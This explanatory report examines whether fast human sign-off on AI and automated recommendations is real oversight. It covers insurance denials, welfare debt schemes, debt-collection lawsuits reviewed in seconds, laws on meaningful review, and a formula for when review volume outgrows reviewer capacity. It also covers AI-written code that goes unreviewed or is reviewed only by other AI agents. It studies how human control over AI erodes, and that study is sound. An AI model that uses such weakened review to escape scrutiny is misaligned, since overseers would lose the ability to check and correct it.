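# Human review of AI recommendations at high volume: review times, loss of control and limits on review rates

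## How an AI recommendation becomes a human-approved decision

At Cigna, a large US health insurer, a computer program compares the diagnosis on a claim with the tests and treatments the company accepts for that diagnosis. Company doctors then sign off on denials for the mismatches in batches, and the patients get letters refusing payment. In 2023 the investigative newsroom ProPublica reported, citing internal records, that the doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each case. Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete".

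Outside insurance, software now also proposes military targets, flags social media posts for removal and writes changes to other software, often under a rule or company policy that a person must approve the result before it takes effect. The proposals can arrive much faster than anyone can examine them. This raises two questions: whether an approval that takes a few seconds still amounts to human control and, if not, whether the law could limit how fast people approve, as it already limits the pace of some other kinds of work. The answers matter because, as Naito argues in *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), AI governance depends on human review, and its rules assume that reviewers can scrutinise everything they approve, whatever the volume.

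The term "AI" covers very different systems here. Cigna's program is essentially a list of which procedures go with which diagnoses, while at the other end are agents that run on large language models, the technology behind chatbots. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which the model plans a step, acts through its available tools, observes the outcome and repeats; the surrounding software may include checkpoints where a person has to approve the next action. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises how EU institutions handle personal data, takes a similarly broad approach in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), which covers automated systems "whether AI-based or not". That seems sensible, since a reviewer with a thousand flagged cases has much the same problem whatever produced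 the flags. However, nobody can review an agent's next thousand actions in advance the way they can review a matching list, where one reading can find the mistakes for every future case.

### From data to action

The process starts with a record, such as an insurance claim, a tax return, a video or a satellite photograph. Collecting it may have taken minutes or years, but that happens before the review, and the reviewer seldom sees anything the record leaves out. Two former Cigna doctors told ProPublica that the claims on the company's denial list lacked basic information such as the patient's race and gender.

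Next, a model either flags some of the records or ranks all of them. A flag is a yes-or-no judgement, such as whether a claim matches. A ranking orders the cases so that a reviewer can start at the top and stop when the working day ends. Either way, the model takes a tiny fraction of the time a person would, because the human labour went into building it. The model also determines which cases nobody reviews. Cigna says its program automatically approves correctly coded claims, so a doctor presumably never sees a claim that the program approves by mistake.

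The recommendation then appears on a screen, alone or with the evidence beside it. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), a self-assessment form for EU institutions, lists some features of a good screen, including a confidence score (usually a percentage estimating how likely the output is to be correct), plain-language reasons for the output and an override button within easy reach. Reviewers spend time at this stage opening files and finding the right page, which adds up over a few hundred cases. If approval takes one click and opening the patient's file takes six, reviewers on a quota will probably not open many files.

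A person then reviews the recommendation, which should be a slow step. A careful reviewer reads the record, compares it with the rule, looks for anything the model could not have known, and approves or rejects the recommendation. At insurers, staff usually enter the claim, a nurse screens it and a medical director reviews it. Former executives put the cost of a refusal at up to a few hundred dollars. Employers pay for the reviewers' time, so they have a motive to shorten reviews. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, compared tax records with the incomes that welfare claimants had reported and issued debt notices where the two disagreed. Staff were formally responsible for validating the notices, but according to the EDPS, many passed them on without proper review, under targets that put volume ahead of accuracy.

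After a person approves a recommendation, the system acts on it, for example by sending a letter, removing a post, running new code or firing a weapon. Some systems act immediately and others wait. The delay is the last chance to prevent harm instead of repairing it.

The remaining checks are appeal, which the affected person starts, and audit, which the organisation or an outside body starts. Both are slow. In ProPublica's story, Cigna refused to pay for a patient's blood test, and an outside doctor found the test justified seven months after it was done. The EDPS checklist suggests auditing a sample of the decision logs, for example a tenth of them. Appeal does not help a patient who pays the bill without contesting it, and neither appeal nor audit can undo an air strike.

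### Who decides, and who could have stepped in

A recommendation proposes what to do, and a decision puts it into effect. The EDPS considers it a mistake for organisations to use this distinction to describe a process as human so long as a person acts last. Before the operator sees a recommendation, the software has already selected the data that count and drawn inferences from them. If the operator accepts the result mainly because a machine produced it, the process is in effect automatic, which is sometimes called "quasi-automation". The EDPS's example is a tool that police in Durham, England, deployed in 2017 to sort suspects into low, moderate and high risk of reoffending. Officers made the final decision on custody but frequently followed the score. That alone does not prove they deferred to it, because they would also often agree with a score that was usually right.

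*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) classifies human roles roughly by what happens if the person does nothing. If nothing takes effect until the person acts, as with the Cigna doctors, the person is a "human in the loop". If the system goes ahead unless someone stops it, the person is a "human on the loop", like an operator who watches a fleet of warehouse robots on a dashboard. Other people only set the rules beforehand and revise them as results come in. One self-driving car can involve all three roles. The driver has to confirm a lane change, may overrule the route, and can adjust the sensitivity of emergency braking in advance but cannot react in time when it happens.

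It may take only a small software change to turn a system that waits for a person's approval (a gate) into one that acts unless the person objects within, say, thirty seconds (a switch). When reviewers at a gate are overloaded, unread cases pile up until they work faster or start approving cases without reading them. With a switch, the system acts on the unread cases when the time runs out.

However, a gate may not ensure human oversight. Each recommendation needs someone to click "approve" before it can take effect, but Baum and Laux say that a person who does so without judgment isn't overseeing anything. They also think that rules set in advance may still work for AI agents that act too fast for anyone to correct case by case.

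### Terms for the flow of cases

An imaginary insurer's program flags 1,200 claims a day for refusal. Its recommendation throughput, the number of recommendations needing human approval that a system issues in a given time, is 1,200 a day. Review time is the time one reviewer spends on one recommendation before approving or rejecting it. At two minutes per claim, reviewing one day's recommendations takes forty hours.

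If the doctors reject or change 36 of the 1,200, the override rate is 3 percent. This may mean that the program is right 97 percent of the time, that the doctors barely looked, or that they disagreed but kept quiet. From 2014 to 2019, for example, Poland's employment offices used a program to sort jobseekers into three categories. Client advisers had the authority to override it, but some local managers discouraged or forbade them from doing so. A high override rate is not reassuring either. The EDPS considers a system unfit for deployment if it needs frequent human intervention to work properly.

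In batch approval, a reviewer approves many recommendations with one action. A former Cigna doctor described submitting fifty denials in ten seconds. The review time for each case is then only an average, the time spent on the batch divided by the number of cases. Batch approval can be reasonable, as when a moderator reads one copy of a spam message and deletes the other four hundred together. It becomes a problem when the cases differ in ways the reviewer has not seen.

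Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it, or to miss what the machine fails to flag. Radiologists in a 2023 study read mammograms much less accurately when an AI system suggested the wrong answer. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026), experienced developers who supervise AI coding agents come to assume that code is correct if it passes its automatic tests, so they miss faults the tests do not cover.

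### Why organisations and laws want a person there

Policymakers who require human involvement seldom explain its purpose. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) identify nine possible purposes in *Humans in the Loop*, including preserving jobs.

The most obvious reason to have a person review AI recommendations is to catch errors. Michigan's unemployment agency ran a system called MIDAS that flagged people for fraud, sent them questionnaires (often to mailboxes nobody was checking), and, if they didn't answer, began taking money from their wages and tax refunds, all without human involvement. A later audit found an error rate of 93 percent. Where a human reviewer took part, 44 percent of the fraud findings were wrong. The cases that went to reviewers may have been different to begin with, and an error rate that high still makes the review a weak check. A reviewer may also know something that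 the data leave out. For example, a doctor whose patient refuses blood transfusions on religious grounds will discount a risk estimate that assumes one is available.

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, requires makers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them, according to the European Commission's *Article 14* page. It is harder to determine what counts as adequate oversight.

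Someone must also answer for the outcome. Crootof and colleagues accept that holding the reviewer responsible may be legitimate if the reviewer has the power, information, judgment and time to make the final decision. A reviewer who lacks these can still be blamed. The researcher M.C. Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact in a crash. Here, the person takes the blame, which protects the technology and the people who designed, bought or deployed it.

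Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people subject to certain fully automated decisions the right to obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the result.

These purposes need very different amounts of time. A one-second signature is enough to assign responsibility, at least on paper, but a second is too short to find a mistake in a medical file or hear a person out. An insurer and its critics can therefore disagree about whether the same signature was adequate, because they expect it to serve different purposes. Crootof and colleagues also list friction as a purpose, meaning that a human is sometimes included because humans are slow. Faster review defeats that purpose even if it catches every error.

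### Bainbridge's irony

In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) described the difficulty of having people supervise automated systems, mainly in industrial process plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. Designers automated whatever they knew how to automate and left the rest to the operator, including monitoring the machine, which people do badly. Citing vigilance experiments, Bainbridge wrote that even a highly motivated person can keep effective visual attention for only about half an hour on a source where very little happens. Requiring the operator to keep a log does not solve the problem, because people can write numbers down without noticing what they are.

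The company installed the computer because it did the job better than the operator, and then asked the operator to check it. No human can verify the computer's calculations as fast as it makes them, so the operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable. If human judgment was not good enough for the original task, it is hard to see why anyone should trust it to check the results. Bainbridge called this checking an impossible task. Operators also lose skill without practice, so one who has only monitored for years may be a beginner again when the machine fails.

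Those operators were watching one continuous process for a rare breakdown. A claims doctor or a content moderator has to act on each of a stream of separate cases, so the half-hour figure does not carry over directly. Most of the other points do, since the reviewer still gets little practice at deciding unaided and the machine is still far quicker. Mitchell and colleagues see the same irony in language-model agents, whose users approve one request after another until they stop paying close attention, which is called "approval fatigue". Some of the evidence comes from developers' own accounts of their work.

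Bainbridge wrote that if an operator must monitor the details of a computer's decisions, the computer has to use methods and criteria the operator can follow, and decide at a rate the operator can keep up with, even when that is not the most efficient way to run it.

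## What makes a human review meaningful

A human review is meaningful if the reviewer has the information, time, competence and authority to change the outcome, and uses them. A doctor who reviews a recommendation by an insurer's program to refuse a scan needs the patient's file, enough time to read the relevant pages, enough medical knowledge to recognise a bad refusal, and the power to approve the scan. If the doctor has all of this but signs the refusal without opening the file, the review is only nominal, even though the records show a human decision.

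An organisation can supply or withhold most of these conditions. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, argue that human review may be oversight in name only if reviewers lack time, evidence or authority. It is harder to ensure that reviewers use what they have. Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026), in *Signals in the Noise*, a study of how to detect AI systems operating outside human control, report that people review the output of AI agents less critically as the agents prove useful. The study draws on existing literature and interviews with fourteen experts, so this claim is closer to informed opinion than to measurement.

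One way to tell whether a review is meaningful or nominal is to ask what would have happened if the recommendation had been wrong. A single missed mistake proves little, because careful reviewers sometimes miss them too. But if a reviewer would have approved bad recommendations as readily as good ones, the review made no difference.

Legal responsibility and later appeal are separate from whether a review is meaningful. The threat of liability may encourage reviewers to read carefully, but it does not give them more time, and an appeal usually starts only after the decision has taken effect.

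The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a broader standard in 2018, for meaningful human control over autonomous systems such as weapons and self-driving cars. Their "tracking" condition is that the system's behaviour changes when the relevant human reasons or the facts of the situation change. Their "tracing" condition is that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do and recognises their moral responsibility for the results. An insurer's program fails the tracking condition if a patient's unusual history should change the outcome but nothing in the process can respond to it. It fails the tracing condition if the doctor who signs doesn't understand the program and nobody else takes responsibility for it. Neither condition requires a person to approve each action, and a system could fail both even if a person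 approves every case.

### What the laws ask of a reviewer

Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so organisations have a reason to put a person at the end of the process and say that the article does not apply. EU data protection authorities said in guidance they revised in 2018 that human involvement has to be more than a token gesture. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data.

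European courts have since looked at how much influence the person really had. In the SCHUFA case of 2023, the EU Court of Justice held that a credit agency's automated score can be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to grant a loan. The process can therefore fall under Article 22 even if a bank employee formally makes the final decision. The same year, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated over suspected fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court was not persuaded that their role was much more than symbolic.

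Newer laws include the idea of meaningful review in their text. The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 treats a decision as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in taking it. As signed in December 2024, New York's LOADinG Act, which concerns state agencies, defined meaningful human review as review by people who understood the system's risks and limitations, were trained in its use, and had the authority to alter its decisions. California's privacy regulations on automated decisions require a reviewer to know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be designed so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop them.

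None of these laws sets a minimum review time or a maximum caseload. Time matters only by implication, since a reviewer can't consider all the relevant data in a file faster than they can read it. A regulator who thinks a review was too quick has to make that argument case by case.

### A lawsuit reviewed in four seconds

US courts have had to decide what makes a human review meaningful in debt collection cases. Companies buy unpaid credit card debts in bulk and hire law firms, which automate most of the work, to sue the debtors. A federal law, the Fair Debt Collection Practices Act, forbids debt collectors from misleading people, including by falsely implying that a communication comes from a lawyer. The courts therefore have to decide how much a lawyer must do before signing one.

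In *Daniel Bock, Jr. v. Pressler and Pressler, LLP*, Judge Kevin McNulty (2014) of the federal court in New Jersey considered a lawsuit over a credit card debt of $8,021.57. Midland Funding had bought the debt, hired the law firm Pressler and Pressler to collect it, and sent the firm the account data electronically. Software checked whether Bock was dead or bankrupt and whether his address was valid, and non-lawyer staff checked that the data were complete and the debt was not too old to sue over. The staff filled in a standard complaint, the document that starts a lawsuit, and put it in a queue for Ralph Gulko, the lawyer who approved the firm's complaints in New Jersey.

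Gulko had the complaint on one screen and a summary of the account, with any warnings from the earlier checks, on the other. If nothing looked wrong, he typed "GD", for "good", which generated his electronic signature and sent the complaint on for filing. He usually reviewed 300 to 400 complaints a day, and sometimes as many as 1,000. On October 20, 2011 he reviewed 673 and rejected 10, an override rate of about 1.5 percent. According to computer records, he had Bock's file open for four seconds.

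Even if Gulko had spent an eight-hour day on nothing else, he would have had an average of 43 seconds per complaint. The allegations against Bock are about seventy words long, and most people would need over fifteen seconds to read them once. Because of the form's wording, they also make HSBC, the bank that issued the card, look like a defendant, a mistake that a careful reader might have noticed.

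McNulty ruled against the firm. He held that a signed complaint is misleading unless the lawyer has drafted or carefully reviewed it and has made a reasonable inquiry, enough to believe in good faith that the facts and the law support the claim. Gulko had done neither. The firm would probably have failed the inquiry requirement even if Gulko had spent a minute on the complaint. The complaint's first allegation was that Midland owned the debt, but nobody at the firm had looked at Bock's card agreement or at the document that transferred the debt to Midland.

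The firm argued that consumer debt cases are simple and that the allegations against Bock were not false. McNulty did not object to automation itself, and he considered the truth of the allegations irrelevant. He found that the firm had misled by implying that a lawyer had been meaningfully involved. Checks by other staff were not enough, because the signature implied a lawyer's own judgment, and those checks mostly covered basic details and obvious obstacles such as bankruptcy.

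McNulty wrote that "whatever reasonable attorney review may be, a four-second scan is not it", but he did not say how long would have been enough. He left some room for fast approvals, since the four seconds might have mattered less if Gulko had learned the relevant contents of the card agreement or the transfer documents in some other way.

The older cases that McNulty relied on were mostly about collection letters. In *Clomon v. Jackson* (1993), a debt collector sent about a million letters a year for a magazine publisher, each with a copy of a lawyer's signature. The lawyer had approved the template and the procedure but never looked at individual files, and an appeals court found the letters misleading. In *Nielsen v. Dickerson* (2002), the lawyer looked at nearly all the accounts, for perhaps a few seconds each. The court still found a violation, because he had only checked the creditor's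 data for errors and had not independently assessed the debts. The most demanding of these rulings, *Miller v. Upton, Cohen & Slamowitz* (2009), concerned a lawsuit as well as a letter, and required the lawyer to examine at least the credit card agreement and the client's own collection files.

### How the case ended

Pressler appealed, and two US agencies that enforce consumer law, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) and the Federal Trade Commission, filed a joint brief. According to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB and FTC File Joint Amicus Brief in FDCPA Case* (2015), they argued that four seconds was too short under any conceivable standard for a lawyer to form a professional judgment. The brief gives four seconds as the lawyer's average review time, whereas McNulty's opinion gives it only for Bock's complaint.

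The appeals court set the judgment aside in 2016 without deciding whether four seconds was enough. The Supreme Court had just ruled in another case on when people may sue over intangible harms, so McNulty had to determine whether Bock had suffered a real injury. In a second opinion, McNulty (2017) found that Bock had, and said he would restore the judgment. The two sides had agreed on damages of $1,000.

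The second opinion limits how far the case applies to AI. McNulty explained that a debtor has no right under this law to have a lawyer review the lawsuit, only a right to truthful information about whether a lawyer did. An insurer could comply with a similar rule by telling patients that a computer had refused their claims and nobody had checked. The case shows that a judge can find a review too short to count, but it does not create a general duty to review. Other courts are also free to reject the ruling, because it comes from a single trial judge.

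### Orders that list tasks instead of minutes

In 2014 the CFPB also sued a Georgia law firm, Frederick J. Hanna & Associates, over the practice. According to the CFPB, the firm had filed more than 350,000 debt collection lawsuits in Georgia alone between 2009 and 2013. Goodwin's *CFPB Settles with Law Firm* (2015) summarises the allegations that support staff decided which debtors to sue and drafted the complaints, and that lawyers spent less than a minute reviewing each one.

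The firm settled without admitting the allegations and agreed to a $3.1 million penalty. The court's order, *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau v. Frederick J. Hanna & Associates, P.C.* (2016), sets no minimum review time. Before the firm sues anyone, the lawyer responsible must log in to that person's account, which leaves an electronic record, and review original documents that show the person's name, part of the account number and the amount claimed. The lawyer must also use reliable methods to confirm that the debt is not too old to sue over, that bankruptcy has not wiped it out, and that the firm has the right person and address. The lawyer must then certify that the lawsuit complies with the order.

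Pressler and Pressler agreed to a similar order later that year, also without admitting wrongdoing. The CFPB said that the firm filed hundreds of thousands of lawsuits between 2009 and 2014, and that its lawyers generally spent less than a few minutes on each case, and sometimes less than 30 seconds. The firm won the vast majority by default because the people it sued did not defend themselves, so being able to challenge a baseless claim in court gave them little protection in practice.

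A list of required tasks has an advantage over a minimum time, which a lawyer could meet by leaving the file open without reading it. The list also slows the work down without setting a time limit. If the required steps take five minutes per complaint, Gulko's 673 complaints would take 56 hours. But a login only proves that someone opened the file, and a hurried lawyer can certify compliance as quickly as Gulko typed "GD". Someone would still have to check now and then that the lawyers were reading the documents.

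### Hard cases

An approval that takes four seconds can be a meaningful review. If a content moderator recognises an exact copy of a spam message she has already examined, and the rule depends only on the text, she can properly approve its removal that quickly. Rejections are often this easy too. Gulko could reject a complaint because of a single bankruptcy warning on the second screen, so his ten rejections that day may have been good reviews. To approve a complaint, however, he had to be satisfied on every point.

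A correct result does not make a review meaningful. Pressler pointed out that Bock did not deny owing the money, so Gulko's approval may well have been right. But Gulko would presumably have approved the complaint just as quickly if Midland had never properly acquired the debt, because he had not seen the documents he needed to check this.

An employee who reads each file attentively for ten minutes but has no power to reject the recommendation is not doing a meaningful review, because nothing the employee notices can change the outcome. The employee's reading could become part of a meaningful review if the employee can refer doubtful cases to someone who has the power to reject them and looks into them properly. Formal power may not be enough, however. The Polish employment advisers could override the program, but their managers discouraged them from doing so.

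A reviewer who carefully reads a machine-written summary can catch a recommendation that does not follow from it, but usually can't tell if the summary omits or misstates something important. Gulko was in roughly this position. The complaint and the summary came from the same data, so comparing them could reveal copying errors but not errors in the data. The court in *Miller* had dismissed a review of details this basic as the equivalent of "name, rank, and serial number".

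Summaries by language models may be more of a problem, because they can read just as smoothly when the evidence is weak. Kasneci and Kasneci call this "uncertainty laundering" and recommend that systems show the exact passages that support a claim. The reviewer can then check the important points without reading the whole file, although this does not help if the system overlooked a relevant passage. Reading only the summary seems defensible if someone regularly compares a sample of summaries with the originals and the errors they find are rare and minor.

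Batch approval by someone who has carefully checked the rule is the hardest case, and a US court has considered a similar one. In *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau v. Weltman, Weinberg & Reis Co., L.P.A.*, Judge Donald Nugent (2018) of the federal court in northern Ohio heard evidence that a law firm had sent 4.2 million demand letters from templates in a little over six years, or more than 1,800 a day. The firm did not require a lawyer to look at an account before a letter went out. The CFPB argued that the letters, which had "Attorneys at Law" at the top, misled people about the lawyers' involvement.

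Nugent ruled against the CFPB, finding that the lawyers were meaningfully involved because they had vetted the creditors, sampled account documents, set the criteria for screening out accounts, written the templates and overseen audits. The trial also showed how broadly the phrase can be applied. The CFPB's own expert witness, a marketing professor, had left much of the work on his survey to other people, but testified that he was "meaningfully involved" because they worked under his guidance.

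This is hard to reconcile with *Clomon*, where a lawyer had also approved the template and the procedure. One difference is that no individual lawyer signed Weltman's letters, and its lawyers seem to have done far more work beforehand. Weltman did require a lawyer to review the account before the firm sued anyone. Nugent also found no evidence that the references to lawyers had influenced anyone's decision to pay. That alone would have defeated the CFPB's case.

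Weltman's lawyers had reviewed a rule and the process for applying it, but not the facts of each account. A doctor who has studied Cigna's list can vouch for it, but not for the refusal of an unlisted test to a patient whose unusual history makes that test necessary. Checking the list is not enough if the insurer has promised, or state insurance law requires, that a doctor will review each claim.

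### Whether time is a condition or only evidence

For a review to be meaningful, the reviewer needs enough time to take in everything the decision depends on that they do not already know. That may be a second or two for a duplicate spam message and several hours for a complicated medical file, so no single threshold could separate meaningful from nominal review in every field. Enough time does not guarantee a meaningful review, because a reviewer can spend ten minutes on a case without paying attention or without the power to change anything.

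Recorded review time is much better evidence that a review was inadequate than that it was adequate. Four seconds is enough to show that Gulko did not read a card agreement while Bock's file was open, but four minutes would not have shown that he did. To interpret the figure, an investigator also has to know what the reviewer needed to examine and what the reviewer had learned beforehand.

Average review times can hide very different reviews. If a reviewer spends one second on each of ninety duplicates and five minutes on each of ten difficult cases, the average is 31 seconds. A colleague who spends 31 seconds on every case has the same average and may not have examined any of the difficult ones properly.

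## How many recommendations a team of reviewers can check

Reviewers can examine every recommendation properly only if they have at least as many hours as the cases require. Naito writes this as V × L ≤ C. V is the recommendation throughput over a given period, L is the reviewer time each case needs at the depth the organisation requires, and C is the review capacity, here the reviewer time available in that period.

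Suppose ten reviewers each have six hours a day for reviewing after breaks, meetings and paperwork. Together they have 60 hours, or 3,600 minutes, so at ten minutes per case they can check 360 cases. If the system issues 3,600 recommendations and the team has to decide all of them that day, reviewers can spend an average of one minute on each.

Better training can't change that one-minute average, because average review time is reviewer hours divided by cases. Anyone who knows a team's staffing and output can calculate its maximum average review time. The figure of 43 seconds per complaint for Gulko, the debt collection lawyer, was calculated the same way.

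L is harder to determine than V or C. An organisation can count its cases and staff hours, but it has to decide how deep a review should go, and it can nominally satisfy the inequality by declaring that one minute is enough. Naito calls the constraint an uncalibrated hypothesis. Cases also need different amounts of time. If 3,240 of the 3,600 are simple enough to decide in 20 seconds, they take 18 hours, which leaves seven minutes for each of the other 360. That helps only if the team can tell which cases are simple before reading them.

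Naito also gives a formula for the number of errors that get through, V × p × (1 − d), where p is the share of recommendations that are wrong and d is the share of errors that reviewers catch. As an invented example, suppose 2.5 percent of recommendations are wrong. Careful reviewers of 360 cases might catch six of the nine errors and miss three. Hurried reviewers of 3,600 cases might catch eighteen of the ninety errors and miss seventy-two. The organisation sees only the errors its reviewers catch, and that number has tripled, so its records could make the review look more effective than before.

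### What gives way

If the cases need more time than the team has, the organisation can let them pile up, let some recommendations take effect without review, hire more reviewers, or give each case less time. Most overloaded teams probably do some of each.

A backlog forms when recommendations can't take effect without approval and nobody enforces a deadline. The team in the example would fall behind by 3,240 cases a day. After twenty working days it would have an easily noticed backlog of 64,800 cases, and a new case would wait 180 working days for its turn.

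Cases go unreviewed when the rules allow it, or when the system acts by itself after the time to object runs out. An organisation may openly choose to leave some cases unreviewed, for instance by having its reviewers read the 360 riskiest and accepting the AI's recommendations on the rest.

The organisation would need a hundred reviewers to give every case ten minutes. It will hire them only if it can find qualified people and if mistakes cost it more than the salaries would. Mistakes are less likely to cost it that much when somebody else pays for them.

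If every case needs a signature and none can wait, a team with a fixed budget can handle more cases only by spending less time on each. This can happen without anyone deciding it, and it is hard to see from outside. Romanchuk and Bondar (2026) point out in *The Responsibility Vacuum*, a theoretical paper on AI-written software, that an approval leaves the same record whether the reviewer inspected the work closely or glanced at some automatic test results. A manager who tracks the length of the queue but not the time per case will see only that the team is keeping up.

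### How people work under load

People who model queues often assume that a worker takes the same time over a job however many jobs are waiting. Kc and Terwiesch (2009), in *The Impact of Work Load on Service Time and Patient Safety*, tested this assumption using a large US teaching hospital's records of about 3,000 heart and chest surgery patients and more than 17,000 trips by patient transport staff.

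Both services sped up when they were busy. A 20 percent rise in load cut about half a minute from the average 13-minute trip. In the surgery unit, a 10 percent rise in load shortened patients' stays by more than two days, or about a fifth. The speed-up did not last, and after a week in which the load was 1 percent above average, surgical stays were almost six hours longer. A 10 percent increase in this sustained overwork went with a 2 percent increase in the likelihood of death. Kc and Terwiesch also linked high load to early discharge, and early discharge to a small increase in mortality.

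The study includes transporters' trips because a transporter has to finish each trip, whereas a surgery unit can shorten a stay by sending the patient home too soon. Reviewing a recommendation is more like the hospital stay, since a reviewer can stop reading at any point and still record a decision. However, the study is observational and covers one hospital, and a patient's length of stay does not measure how long a doctor spends thinking about the patient.

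The workloads in the study also varied far less than the volume of AI recommendations can. People may get through a busy week by working faster, but they won't get through ten times as many cases without changing how they handle each one. *Past the Point of Speeding Up* (2017), another study of workload in health services, describes employees who cut processing times when they are busy, and a saturation point beyond which more work makes the service less efficient.

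### Growth that outpaces hiring

Naito assumes that each year the load, V × L, grows by a fixed percentage, while hiring and training add a fixed amount of capacity. Under those assumptions, the load always exceeds capacity eventually, however much spare capacity the team starts with.

If s is the initial capacity divided by the initial load, g the yearly growth of the load, and a the capacity added each year as a share of the initial capacity, then the load catches up after t years, where

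(1 + g)^t = s(1 + at).

Taking logarithms gives t = [ln s + ln(1 + at)] / ln(1 + g). Slack and hiring appear only inside logarithms, so large increases in either increase t only slightly.

Suppose the ten reviewers start with 180 ten-minute cases a day, half of what they can handle, and the load grows 30 percent a year. Without hiring, they reach capacity after ln 2 / ln 1.3, or 2.6 years. Doubling the team to twenty adds another 2.6 years. Adding one reviewer a year to the original ten extends the initial 2.6 years only to about 3.9. Even a permanent 95 percent cut in the load would add only 11.4 years. If the load grew 15 percent a year instead, the original team would last about five years.

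The mathematics, which Naito calls elementary, is correct, but it describes a real organisation only if its assumptions hold. The 30 percent is an example, not an estimate, and no load grows by a fixed percentage forever. For example, an insurer's program can't flag more claims than patients file. Naito also applies the argument only where anyone may submit material, as at a patent office, and excludes hospitals that use AI to diagnose a caseload they control. An insurer that runs its own program could also make it flag fewer claims, so if its doctors are overloaded, that is partly the insurer's choice.

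A more serious doubt is whether the time needed per case will stay the same. If better tools cut it by 23 percent a year without making the review worse, reviewers could handle 30 percent more cases each year with no added load. Naito argues that such tools can raise a reviewer's output only up to a limit, and that an accountable person who relies on an AI checker still has to verify the checker. A limit is plausible for a tool that only finds the right page faster, but if a tool does most of the checking, whether there is a limit depends on how often the person has to verify it. The proposition cannot establish how often that is.

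### Code written by AI

These pressures are easy to study in software because programmers keep detailed records of their work. A programmer usually proposes a change to shared code as a "pull request". Colleagues can comment on it or ask for corrections, and once someone approves it, the change is merged into the main version.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's AI model, Claude, wrote more than 80 percent of the code merged there in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. It also reports that the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. A Chinese financial news report, 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026), says the company's later securities filing put Claude's share of contributions above 90 percent in September, and daily code per engineer in the third quarter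 at more than 45 times the 2024 average. The eightfold figure counts merged code and the 45-fold figure counts contributed code, so the different counting methods may explain part of the increase.

Anthropic warns that lines of code overstate the gain in productivity. They are also only a rough measure of review load, since a thousand routine lines may need less thought than ten delicate ones. But its engineers both direct the writing of code and review it, so code per engineer is roughly the amount each would have to read. An engineer who spent an hour a day on review in 2024 would need eight hours a day to read eight times as much code at the same pace. Anthropic describes human code review as "a new bottleneck".

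The growth is also much faster than in Naito's example. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, which announces an AI reviewer the company sells, reports that code per engineer grew 200 percent in a year. If the review load grew at that rate, doubling the number of reviewers would keep up with it for less than eight months. Customers told the company that many of their pull requests got "skims rather than deep reads". At Anthropic, 16 percent of pull requests received substantive review comments before the company started using the AI reviewer, and 54 percent did afterwards.

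The team behind Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, now aims for the least human review time "that doesn't raise reverts or incidents" (Wang, 2026, *How the Claude Code team does code review*). A revert removes a change that has already been merged. In effect, the team is trying to find L by experiment. *Claude Reviewing Claude* (paddo, 2026), a programmer's commentary on the process, describes a classifier that sorts changes by risk and decides how many people, if any, must review each one. From June to September, the number of merged pull requests more than doubled, while the share that the team had to revert fell by more than 40 percent.

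That is encouraging, but the absolute number of reverts may have changed little, and people revert only the faults they notice. The method also works only if mistakes show up quickly and someone can undo them. paddo objects that the AI reviewers are Claude too. In paddo's logs, a second model reviewed 51 changes that Claude had already passed and found serious bugs in 29. One programmer's logs can't establish a general rate, and the changes may have been unusually risky.

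### How long people spend on AI-written changes

Studies of public software projects usually count comments or measure the time until a change is merged, which includes waiting. They seldom measure how long reviewers spent reading. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that the median time to merge was shorter for agents' pull requests than for people's in every month it covered. Agents' pull requests were also more likely to get no review, though that gap was narrowing.

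AI-generated changes can be merged faster and still be reviewed carefully. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) compared five agents with human programmers and found that all five had their changes merged faster on average, but four drew more comments on their changes than humans did. One explanation it offers is that agents' changes may be narrower. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers went through 11.8 percent more rounds on AI-generated code. So the AI-generated changes that people do review may well take more work to review than human ones.

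Many agent-written pull requests get no recorded review from a person. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined 33,596 of them in popular projects. Its counts imply that about 39 percent had a recorded review of any kind, and that people took part in the review of only about 16 percent. Only other agents reviewed the rest of the 39 percent. Some maintainers may have read changes without leaving a comment. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) describes a study by Khelifi and colleagues in which the median pull request had no comment on specific lines, whether a person or an agent wrote it. The study also found that people intervened in a smaller share of agents' changes than of human-written ones.

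A figure from Faros AI, a company that sells tools for measuring programmers' work, seems to show the opposite. *The 80% Threshold* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that teams that use AI heavily merge 98 percent more pull requests and that their review time is 91 percent higher. If review time meant the time spent reading each change, these teams would be spending almost four times as many hours on review. It seems more likely that much of the increase is time that changes spend waiting in a backlog.

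Other teams let more changes through without review. Trellis (2026) published data on its own programmers, whose average number of comments per pull request fell from 0.67 to 0.51. Among reviewed pull requests, the average fell only from 0.89 to 0.84. If unreviewed pull requests have no comments, these averages imply that the share reviewed fell from about 75 to 61 percent. The team seems to have reviewed a smaller share of its pull requests, in about as much depth as before.

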